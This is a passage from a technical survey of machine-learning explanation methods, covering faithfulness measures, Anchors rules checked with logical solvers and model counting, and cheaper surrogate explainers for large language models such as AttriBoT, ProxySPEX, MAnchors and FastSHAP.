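Unfamiliar inputs also complicate comparisons between image classifiers. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the size of a ReX subset indicates how well a classifier handles such inputs. If so, the classifiers with small subsets in their study may need less of the object, or they may be less affected by large areas of zeros.

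### Exact outputs, conflicting verdicts

Measures of faithfulness can disagree even when every model output is exact and every input is familiar. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model that has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns an importance to every feature, and apply three measures:

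- Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the two most important features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those two features are missing. Higher is better.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's stated importance and the real effect of removing it alone. Lower is better.

| Two most important features | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity |
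| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | **0** |
| 2 and 3 | **13** | 15 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | **19** | 28 |

Each measure favors a different explanation. The explanation that selects features 1 and 2 gives the correct effect of removing each feature individually (12, 3, 2 and 1), but it comes last on the other two measures. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 when the other three features are present, but features 1 and 2 alone score only 1. Feature 1 matters mainly in combination with features that this explanation ranks low.

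Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures in a common form, which shows that the measures differ only in which altered inputs they try, which responses they count in the explanation's favor, and how they combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine these choices, which should instead depend on the explanation's purpose. On this view, the robust score of 98% and the zero-baseline score of 46% for the same MNIST subsets are both correct but measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

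Shanklin and colleagues' main example is consumer credit. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, partly so that applicants can see where they fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that replaces an applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile and measures how the score changes. Comparing applicants with an approved profile shows where they fell short better than setting their income and debts to zero. Shanklin and colleagues still find that the credit setting doesn't justify every choice in the procedure.

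### What newer methods do about it

Some recent explainers keep the pass-or-fail check but apply it to fewer units. *DD-CAM* (2026) tests subsets of an image classifier's internal components instead of its pixels, setting the activations of components outside the subset to zero. Using a technique from software debugging, it divides the components into groups, tests each group and its complement, and narrows the search until removing any one remaining component would change the label. The resulting subset is minimal in the same weaker sense as one found by exact SIS.

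SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. At each step, it blends the photograph with a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy, leaving pixels with high weights as they were. It then runs the network on the blend and changes the weights to bring the output closer to that for the original photograph while keeping the total weight small. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, but there is no final pass-or-fail check. In the main comparison with other explainers, SEAMS took 6,000 forward and backward passes, or 49 seconds, per photograph.

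The replacement rule has a large effect here too. Trędowicz and colleagues took finished masks for ten photographs and filled in the rest of each image with either plain gray or a blurred copy. The network's average confidence in the original class was 68% with gray and 93% with blur. For a photograph of a coucal, a type of bird, it rose from 26% to 100%. SEAMS had optimized its masks with blurred surroundings, and the network evidently used the coarse shapes and colors that remained. The researchers therefore describe the masks as sufficient only together with the images used to fill the gaps.

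They also scored SEAMS and nine other explainers using Rong and colleagues' fill-in technique, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbors. The table shows results for three of the explainers on one vision transformer. The last two columns give the network's confidence, averaged over many proportions of pixels.

| Method | Confidence with only the top 10% of pixels (higher is better) | Average as more top pixels are kept (higher is better) | Average as more top pixels are removed (lower is better) |
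| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAMS | **74.2%** | 80.2% | 39.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0% | **83.1%** | 51.2% |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 71.3% | **23.2%** |

SEAMS scored highest of the ten methods on the first measure, integrated gradients scored highest on the second, and LeGrad, an explainer designed for transformers, tied for first on the third. SEAMS is designed to find a small sufficient set, which is what the first measure rewards. Even so, running it longer can lower its score on that measure. On 100 photographs, the score was 79.6% with 50 optimization steps and 73.1% with 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs shrink the masks, leaving fewer than the required 10% of pixels with a meaningful rank.

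The most informative control was a set of randomly scattered pixels. On a smaller vision transformer, keeping the top 10% of pixels from SEAMS left the network with 58.8% confidence, compared with 51.6% for random pixels, 28.3% for integrated gradients, and 13.5% for a solid box covering the center of the image. Scattered pixels do well because the fill-in technique can reconstruct much of a photograph from samples spread evenly across it. When Carter and colleagues used zeros as the fill in their ImageNet tests, random pixels were almost useless.

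Part of SEAMS's lead over integrated gradients may therefore come from where the pixels lie and how well the fill-in technique can work with them. Its lead over random pixels is better evidence that it finds useful pixels. That lead also appeared when Trędowicz and colleagues gave the same pixels to a ConvNeXt network that was not used to make the masks. The network's confidence was 53.6% with the SEAMS pixels and 43.9% with random ones.

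## Checking sampled explanations with logical solvers and exact counting

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule, such as "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". It estimates how often the rule holds from sampled model calls, so it can accept a rule that fails more often than estimated. In 2019, researchers tested its rules on models small enough to translate into logical formulas. For such models, a solver can find any input that breaks a rule, and a counting program can estimate how many such inputs exist.

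### How Anchors builds a rule

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) judge a rule $A$ by its precision and coverage. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original input $x$. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)\right], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[A(z)\right]$$

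Anchors searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least 0.95. This is probabilistic sufficiency, except that a condition may restrict a feature to a range, such as an age from 29 to 37, instead of an exact value.

Both measures depend on the sampling distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which differs by type of data. For tables, Anchors takes whole rows from a set of real records and fixes only the features in the rule. For text, the 2018 method replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it pastes another picture over the regions outside the rule.

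The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the loan applicant with a steady income, a guarantor and debt, the candidates for the first condition are "income", "guarantor" and "debt". If all combinations of the three features are equally likely, the true precision is 3/4 for "income", 1/2 for "guarantor" and 1/4 for "debt". Anchors has to estimate these precisions with as few model calls as possible.

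This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each model call is one play. Anchors uses KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval around every candidate's precision. Each round, it selects the candidate with the highest estimated precision (the leader) and the other candidate whose interval has the highest upper end (the rival). It calls the model once more for each and updates both intervals. It stops when the top of the rival's interval is no more than 0.1 above the bottom of the leader's. In the loan example, "debt" soon falls behind, and most later calls go to "income" and "guarantor".

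Anchors then samples the winning candidate until it can place the precision above or below 0.95 with high confidence. "Income" falls below 0.95, so Anchors adds a second condition. "Income and guarantor" has a precision of 1 and "income and debt" has a precision of 1/2, so Anchors returns the first, which covers a quarter of all combinations.

The full method keeps the ten best partial rules at each step, because an early mistake would otherwise be permanent. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an earlier method that kept only one rule and used Hoeffding's inequality to compare candidates.

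### What Anchors promises

The formal promise involves two probabilities:

$$\Pr\left[\text{prec}(A) \ge 0.95\right] \ge 0.95$$

The 0.95 inside the brackets allows the rule to fail on up to 5% of the inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The 0.95 outside allows the search to return a rule that fails more often than that, with a probability of up to 5%. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, keeps the same definition.

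Ribeiro and colleagues tested the promised precision on real records not used to build the rules. Across three datasets and three types of model, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and seven of the nine averages were above 95%. Average coverage, the share of records a rule applied to, ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

The informal description of anchors is stronger, saying that changes to the other features "do not matter", although the next sentence adds that the prediction is "(almost) always" the same. A reader could easily take such a rule to have no exceptions. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) distinguishes anchors from exact logical explanations, which preserve the label with probability 1, and describes anchors as a probabilistic extension of them.

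### Finding a toad under a rule for reptiles

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tested Anchors and LIME explanations of boosted-tree models against the exact standard. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees and predicts the class with the highest total. The paper's example is a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one feature per tree.

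| Class | Feature tested | Score if present | Score if absent | Pit viper | Toad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
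| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venom | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

The model correctly labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explained this with a rule of four conditions: no hair, no milk, no fins, and a condition on teeth. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. The rule leaves out tail and venom, the two features that separate the toad from the viper in this model. The rule also includes hair and teeth, which none of the seven trees uses.

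To find such cases automatically, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into constraints. Each feature becomes a true-or-false variable, except that a numerical feature such as age needs one variable for each threshold the trees compare it with. Each path through a tree becomes an implication, such as "if there is a tail, the first tree's score is −0.0547". Further constraints add up the trees' scores for each class.

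They then add the rule's conditions and the requirement that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. The Z3 solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, those values describe an input that obeys the rule but can get a different label. If it proves that none exist, the rule is robustly sufficient over every combination of feature values. One query is enough to decide this, and further queries can list more counterexamples to show when the rule fails.

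### Repairing and shortening rules

When a rule has a counterexample, the tool builds a correct rule that reuses as much of the original as possible. It starts with every feature of the input fixed and tries freeing them one at a time, using a solver to check each step. It tries features outside the original rule first, so those in the rule are the most likely to stay.

The repaired rule for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The repair kept two of Anchors' conditions, dropped the two that the model ignores, and added four. The table shows that the new rule has no exceptions. Without venom, the reptile score falls to −0.0445, but the six conditions keep every other class's score at −0.0537 or lower. If the tool had tried to drop the tail condition before the venom condition, it would have kept venom instead of the tail.

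The repaired rule is minimal, but it isn't guaranteed to be the correct rule closest to the original. Finding the closest one is much harder.

Some rules have no counterexample but contain unnecessary conditions. The tool shortens these by trying to drop each condition in turn. In the animal model, milk alone guarantees the label "mammal", because its score of 0.3615 is higher than any other class can reach, so the tool would shorten "milk and a backbone" to "milk".

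### Results on five datasets

The main experiment used models with 50 trees per class. Ignatiev and colleagues explained every distinct record in five datasets, which each had between 778 and 5,579 distinct records. The adult dataset is used to predict income from census records, lending and german are about credit, and recidivism and compas are about reoffending.

| Dataset (number of features) | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME subsets with a counterexample | Average conditions in an Anchors rule | Average after repair or shortening |
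| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adult (12) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (9) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (15) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (11) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (21) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The last two columns explain much of the variation. On the german data, rules without exceptions averaged nine conditions, and even the smallest possible ones averaged 6.3. Anchors' rules averaged only 2.2, so nearly all of them were bound to have exceptions. The lending model was much simpler. Ribeiro and colleagues had found that, for a similar model, a very high or very low credit score was enough to determine the prediction.

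LIME seems to do better than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the comparison is uneven. LIME scores features, and the user has to set how many it returns, so Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of a minimal subset that the solver had found. On the german data, LIME's subsets therefore had about four times as many features as Anchors' rules, and fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could be counterexamples. LIME also doesn't guarantee that its highest-scoring features are sufficient.

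The solver could shorten at most 1.7% of Anchors' rules on any dataset, compared with up to 20.6% of LIME's subsets.

For these models, validating an explanation took 0.17 seconds or less on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the german data. Repairing an explanation on the german data took about 8 seconds, and finding a smallest rule took 63 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues expect the method to suit small and medium-sized models, because the underlying problems are NP-hard or worse.

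### Counting the exceptions

A counterexample shows that a rule can fail, but not how often. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the frequency for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1. Such a network translates directly into a true-or-false formula. They combined it with the rule and a description of the permitted inputs, then calculated

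$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of permitted inputs that satisfy the rule and keep the label}}{\text{number of permitted inputs that satisfy the rule}}$$

Exact counting was infeasible even for these networks, which had about 25 units per layer, so the researchers used ApproxMC3, a program that divides the solutions at random into groups of similar size, counts one group and scales up. At the settings they chose, its formal guarantee is only that a count has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, so a ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of 3.24. They relied instead on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%, and saw similar accuracy in their own preliminary runs.

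They generated rules for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. On average, Anchors reported a precision above 0.99. The table shows the average difference between its estimate and the counted value.

| Dataset | Gap over all combinations | Gap over combinations near the input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The estimates average above 0.99, so they can hardly be too low, and nearly all of this difference must be overestimation. The counted precision over all combinations was therefore about 0.65 for adult, 0.74 for recidivism and 0.86 for lending.

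Too few samples cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. Anchors keeps sampling until the precision under its own distribution exceeds 0.95 with high probability, and random error would rarely make a precision of 0.65 look like 0.99. The main cause must be that the two methods weight inputs differently. Anchors fills in the free features from real records, while the count gives every combination the same weight. Narodytska and colleagues point out that ordinary random sampling would also work well for the unrestricted case, so sampling all combinations with equal probability would have revealed the same gaps without a solver.

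The last column of the table counts only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. With ten such features of four values each, for example, only about 8% of all combinations qualify. Anchors did better on these nearby inputs, most clearly on adult, but its estimates were still too high by 0.08 to 0.21.

### Which inputs should count

Ribeiro and colleagues defined anchors as rules with high precision under a chosen distribution, so a rule can meet the definition and still have many exceptions. The solver treats a rule that fails on one combination in a million the same as a rule that fails on half of them. The 99.7% figure for the german data therefore shows that almost no rule was robustly sufficient, but not that any rule had a precision below 95%.

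Counting addresses this objection because it measures how often a rule fails. It does not fully address another objection, that many of the counted inputs may never occur. For example, the pit viper rule fixes milk and fins and leaves the model's other five features free, which gives 32 combinations. Only three of these lead to "reptile", so the counted precision is about 9%. But at least half of the 32 describe impossible animals, with feathers and six legs, feathers and no backbone, or six legs and a backbone. Excluding those doubles the precision to about 19% (3 in 16).

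Even when every combination has equal weight, the precision depends on how the features are defined. The calculation above treats "six legs" as a yes-or-no feature, so half of the combinations have six legs. If the number of legs were a feature with six equally likely values, only a sixth of them would, and the precision would be about 16% instead of 9% for the same model and rule.

A solver's formula can also include background knowledge, such as "a husband is male", so that the solver never offers a female husband as a counterexample. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports that the measured correctness of Anchors, LIME and SHAP rises sharply when the check uses such knowledge. Many of the counterexamples in the 2019 audit may therefore have been unrealistic, although the toad was a real example from the dataset. Background knowledge can wrongly exclude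 realistic inputs, because a pattern that holds in every available record may still have exceptions. It also does not account for how common the remaining inputs are.

Real records show how common different inputs are. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which Anchors explains a boosted-tree model's prediction for one census record. With a threshold of 0.95, Anchors built a rule that applied to 1,690 test records, and 1,655 of them (98%) had the same prediction as that record. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, it returned a shorter rule that applied to 7,438 records and still held for 95% of them.

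The three kinds of test give very different results for the same datasets.

| Dataset | Average precision on real test records (boosted trees) | Rules with no counterexample (boosted trees) | Average gap between reported and counted precision (binarized networks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adult | 96.2% | 19.5% | 0.34 |
| recidivism | 94.8% | 0.6% | 0.25 |
| lending | 99.3% | 97.0% | 0.13 |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the models differ between studies, even in the two columns on boosted trees, but they don't contradict each other. Suppose only 4% of real loan applicants with a steady income have debt and no guarantor. The rule "income" then has a precision of 96% on real applicants and 75% by exact counting, and a solver finds a counterexample at once.

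The right test depends on what people use the rule for. The 96% is enough for a bank employee who wants to predict the model's usual decisions, but not for an applicant with debt and no guarantor, because the rule is wrong for everyone in that position. A counterexample identifies this group, which neither percentage does. If such applicants become more common, the rule's precision will also fall, even if the model doesn't change.

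### How random word removal changes rules for text

Nobody can list all possible text inputs, so the result depends even more on how the explainer alters them. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) studied the default version of Anchors' published code, which independently replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" with probability 1/2. The 2018 paper describes using similar words instead. The classifiers in their analysis use weighted word counts and don't have "UNK" in their vocabulary, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it.

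Their simplest example is a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", Anchors returns both words. Now suppose that a review contains "good" once and "very" $m$ times. If the rule fixes only "good", the label stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives:

$$\text{prec}(\{\text{good}\}) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^m}$$

The precision is 0.938 for four occurrences of "very" and 0.969 for five. The fifth occurrence raises it above 0.95, so Anchors selects the shorter rule, which omits "very". Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this in 100 runs of the real program, with some random variation. The precision estimate is correct under this form of sampling, but a reader would wrongly conclude that "good" alone is enough for the model's prediction.

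They also separated the effect of the approximate search from the effect of sampling. They wrote a version that tries every possible rule and compared its rules with the default program's, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either rule. On short restaurant reviews, the average overlap was between 0.87 and 1.00 for five kinds of classifier. On longer Yelp reviews, it was 1.00 for the two simplest classifiers and 0.68 to 0.75 for the other three. The Yelp comparison took more than 24 hours, and the restaurant one took half an hour.

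Lopardo and colleagues prove that a rule never contains a word that has no effect on the model's output, provided that precision is computed exactly and the search is exhaustive. The default program lacks this guarantee, and in one test four of its rules included "indie", which had no effect on the output. They suspect that the approximate search caused this, but note that sampled precision can cause the same error even when the search is exhaustive. The conditions on hair and teeth in the pit viper rule are similar errors on tabular data.

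For linear classifiers, the theory predicts that Anchors chooses the words with the largest positive weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. Lopardo and colleagues replaced the weights with gradients to predict its choices for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. The average overlap with Anchors' rules was between 0.45 and 0.76, and usually higher, up to 0.88, for predictions the network was less sure of. When a network is very confident, many rules pass the test, and Anchors picks one almost at random. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) write in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the program is not designed to find the best rule.

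Lopardo and colleagues suggest using the gradient ranking directly as a faster explainer for networks whose gradients are available. This would avoid the search's randomness, but the explainer would still need to call the model to check that the chosen words preserve the label.

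## Explainers that consult a cheaper substitute for the model

In the *MAnchors* tests, Anchors took an average of 513 seconds to explain one prediction by an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, mostly running the model. An explainer can avoid many of these runs by using a substitute that needs less computation, such as a smaller model, a store of earlier explanations, or a network trained to produce explanations. Researchers usually report how well the substitute does on average, but a user needs to know whether the explanation of a particular input is right.

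### A small model in place of a large one

Liu and colleagues explain GPT-4o by running LIME or Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, on a small open model. Both explainers fit a simple formula to a model's outputs on altered inputs, 1,000 of them in these experiments. The small model has to pass two tests:

1. Before the small model is used on a task, the procedure explains up to 50 sample inputs with each model. For each input it calculates $d = q_{\text{small}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{GPT-4o}}$, where $q$ is the accuracy of the explanation based on that model. The small model passes if the average of $d$ is above zero with 99% confidence.
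2. For each new input, the procedure compares the two models' predictions. If they differ, it explains GPT-4o directly.

Accuracy here is the share of altered inputs for which the explanation's formula correctly predicts GPT-4o's output. The test compares the explanation built with the cheaper substitute against GPT-4o's actual behavior and against an explanation of the same input built by querying GPT-4o itself.

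Running small models locally cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o with LIME to 7% of the full price on sentences from film reviews and 18% on exam questions. The saving is probably smaller on exam questions because the small models disagree with GPT-4o more often there, which triggers the expensive fallback. The small models' explanations were more than 90% as accurate as GPT-4o's own.

That figure is less impressive if most altered inputs keep their label. If, for example, 85% of them do, an explanation that gave every word zero importance would predict 85% of the labels correctly. If GPT-4o's own explanation scored 94%, the zero-importance explanation would reach 90% of that score.

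A practical test by Liu and colleagues is more informative because it includes a random baseline. They ranked the worked examples in a prompt by importance and deleted the least important, as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using the small models' explanations, and 46% at random. Liu and colleagues report that the small models reached 92% of the result from GPT-4o's explanations. Random deletion reached 76%, so the small models closed about two thirds of the gap between random deletion and GPT-4o's explanations.

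The small models' explanations did better at finding examples that an attacker had corrupted. GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews was 94.0% after the researchers removed the examples that these explanations scored as harmful, 94.2% when they used GPT-4o's own explanations instead, and 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

### Same answer, different reasons

Comparing predictions takes little computation, but it can mislead us about when to trust a small model, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens among eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They asked yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded the change in each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers.

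For the typical pair of models, a straight-line fit to one model's answers explained 72% of the variation in the other's ($r^2 = 0.72$). For the effects of removing sentences, $r^2$ was only 0.45, and for the effects of removing single words, it was 0.17.

Part of the gap exists because most models can tell "yes" questions from "no" questions, which raises their agreement on answers. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, $r^2$ was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentence effects. When both models answered correctly, agreement on sentence effects rose to 0.56 for "yes" questions and 0.51 for "no" questions. This supports the rule of using a small model only when its prediction matches the larger model's, although close to half of the variation remains unexplained even then.

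Chlenski and colleagues also checked how often Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open substitute for GPT-4o in their study, picked the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence did not help identify the questions on which it was reliable.

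The study could not include Claude or GPT-5 models because their providers do not release the probabilities it needs. It therefore does not show how well small models explain the newest closed models.

### Scoring the large model's own answer

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use a small model in a way that doesn't require it to give the same answer. The large model answers a question about a document, and the small model only calculates how likely that answer is with and without each sentence. For an answer $R$, a document $C$ and a sentence $s_i$, the score is

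$$\text{effect}_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i)$$

They compared the small models' scores with exact scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. The corresponding $r^2$ values, 0.88 and 0.77, are well above the typical value in the later study by Chlenski and colleagues. The models came from the same family, which should raise the correlation. A few large scores can also dominate it, because usually only a few sentences in a document matter.

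AttriBoT combines the small model with other shortcuts, which differ in their effect on accuracy:

- Caching saves work without changing the method's results, apart from rounding. A language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the text before a removed sentence can be reused. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made scoring 1.6 times as fast.
- Hierarchical scoring removes whole paragraphs first and then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
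- Pruning uses the small model to choose a shortlist of sentences, which the large model then scores. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of the sentences whose scores stood out for the large model.

The large model never scores the other 15%, so it cannot correct those omissions. Pruning is an approximate search that errs by missing sentences.

Together, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times as fast. But even exact scores of this kind are too low for interchangeable text, such as two paragraphs that both contain the answer, and a small model that reproduces the scores perfectly will have the same error.

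AttriBoT's agreement with sentences that people had marked as important fell by only 10% at a 300-fold speedup. It stayed closer to the human annotations than to the large model's scores, so evaluating it against the annotations would have overstated its faithfulness.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces the actions of AI agents back to their sources. Some small models that rarely reproduced an agent's action were still better at locating the annotated sources than a copy of the agent's own model. This suggests that a substitute can find relevant text without acting like the original model, but it is weaker evidence that the original relied on that text.

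### Decision trees fitted to a language model's outputs

A substitute can also be built from scratch for a single input. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) run a language model on randomly masked copies of the input and fit boosted trees to its outputs. They then convert the trees into a formula that weights single features and combinations of features, and keep only the largest weights. About 200 weights were enough on the two tasks where they checked this.

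In the experiments, an input with $n$ features takes between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ model calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. After these calls, the explainer can evaluate the formula any number of times without running the language model. SPEX, an earlier method for finding combinations, needs about 20,000 calls for an input with 100 features.

Random masking can reveal interactions that removing features one at a time would miss. In the three-feature model, a quarter of random masks hide both A and B, so the trees can learn that the output collapses only when both are missing. However, the method relies on the parts of an important combination also being important. If a model's output were high when exactly one of two features was present, neither feature would have an average effect alone, and the trees might never test them together. Butler and colleagues checked 20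 inputs from each of two tasks and found that more than 80% of the parts of important combinations were also important.

They measured accuracy by comparing the formula with the real model on 1,000 new masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \left(\hat f(S) - f(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(f(S) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

Here $f(S)$ is the real output when the model sees only the features in $S$, $\hat f(S)$ is the formula's prediction, and $\bar f$ is the average real output. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than a linear formula fitted to the same number of calls.

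This tests the formula against the real model, but it hardly covers small subsets. If each of 100 features has a 50% chance of being kept, the chance that a mask keeps 20 or fewer is below one in a billion. A formula can therefore have a high $R^2$ and still be wrong about a subset of five words, the kind a sufficiency explainer searches for.

In a second test, Butler and colleagues used the formula to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and ran the real model. The output changed over 20% more than when they removed features chosen by the linear formula. This shows that the trees find influential features, but it doesn't show whether those features are enough on their own to reproduce the output.

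### Reusing rules from earlier inputs

*MAnchors* speeds up Anchors by starting from a rule it has already found for a similar input. While building a rule with 95% precision, Anchors passes through shorter, less precise rules, and MAnchors stores one with about 80% precision. For a new input, it looks for the most similar stored input. If none is similar enough, it runs Anchors in full and stores another rule.

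If MAnchors finds a match, it adapts the stored rule in two steps. It first replaces each feature in the rule with the most similar feature of the new input, without calling the model being explained. For example, "best" in one review might become "nice" in another. MAnchors then runs a small number of samples to drop conditions that contribute little.

The second step adds conditions until the rule reaches the required precision, using the same search and the same sampling of the real model as Anchors. The stored rule therefore sets only the starting point of the search, which still checks the result against the real model before accepting it.

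For Llama 3, this reduced the number of samples by 87% and the average time from 513 to 59 seconds. The gains were smaller for other models, because they run faster and sampling takes up less of the total time. On tables of income data, for instance, the number of samples fell by about half.

The baseline was the original Anchors, which is itself an approximation. Average precision for Llama 3 was nearly identical, but the rules grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma 2, another language model, coverage on film reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13. The extra conditions come from stored rules that fit the new input badly, because the search can add conditions to its starting rule but not remove them.

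In the loan example, this happens if the adapted rule is "debt" and the filter fails to remove it. "Debt" has a precision of 1/4, adding "income" raises it to 1/2, and adding "guarantor" raises it to 1. The search returns all three conditions, although "income and guarantor" would have been enough. The longer rule is correct, but it covers half as many applicants as the shorter one.

The experiments also used a loose confidence setting, so the formal guarantee is weak and permits a 60% chance that a rule falls short of the required precision. The measured precision was much better than that setting would suggest.

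### Networks trained to imitate an explainer

A trained explainer does most of its computation during training. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, trained networks to copy word scores from two computationally intensive methods, integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling. Their networks explained four text classifiers of that period.

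A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For $n$ features and a subset output $v(S)$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

In the three-feature model, A adds 0.9 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so A has a Shapley value of 0.45. B also has 0.45, and C has 0.1.

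Sampling these values for a text of 100 words took about 2,000 model calls, while the trained network needed a single pass. Explaining about 10,000 sentence pairs took 48 hours with sampling and two minutes with the network. But producing the training examples took more than 600 GPU hours. Given the speed of sampling, a user would need to explain roughly 125,000 inputs with the network to recover that time.

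Schwarzenberg and colleagues compared the networks with the compute-intensive explainers. They measured the error by how many samples the compute-intensive method would need to come equally close to its own full result, which used 20 or 25 samples. This number ranged from about 5 to 19 across the four classifiers, so the average match was good. The full results were themselves estimates, and the researchers did not test the highlighted words on the classifiers.

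Some individual explanations were wrong despite the good average. For one positive film review, the network gave "tormented" a strongly negative score, although the method it was copying had not highlighted the word. In a sentence pair, it gave "running" a negative score where the method's score was positive. The researchers suspect that the network had learned what such words usually mean for the classifier and applied this even where the context changed their effect. They say accuracy on new data is generally not guaranteed, and advise against using such networks where explanations must have guaranteed properties.

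### Training without finished explanations

*FastSHAP* removed the need for a collection of expensive examples. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output scores $\phi_i(x)$ whose sums predict the effect of keeping different subsets. For each random subset $S$, the training penalty is

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

Exact Shapley values minimize the average penalty if the subsets come from a particular distribution and the scores always add up to the full change in output. A network that learned perfectly from unlimited data would therefore output exact Shapley values.

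By default, $v(S)$ comes from another trained network, which predicts the original model's output when some features are hidden. The explainer therefore learns from this substitute, and the original model runs only on complete inputs.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tables with 12 to 96 features, comparing its output with nearly exact Shapley values that they had estimated until the results stopped changing. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per input to come as close to these values as FastSHAP did on three of the tables, and the best sampling method needed at least 200. FastSHAP also did well on one table when they calculated $v(S)$ from the original model.

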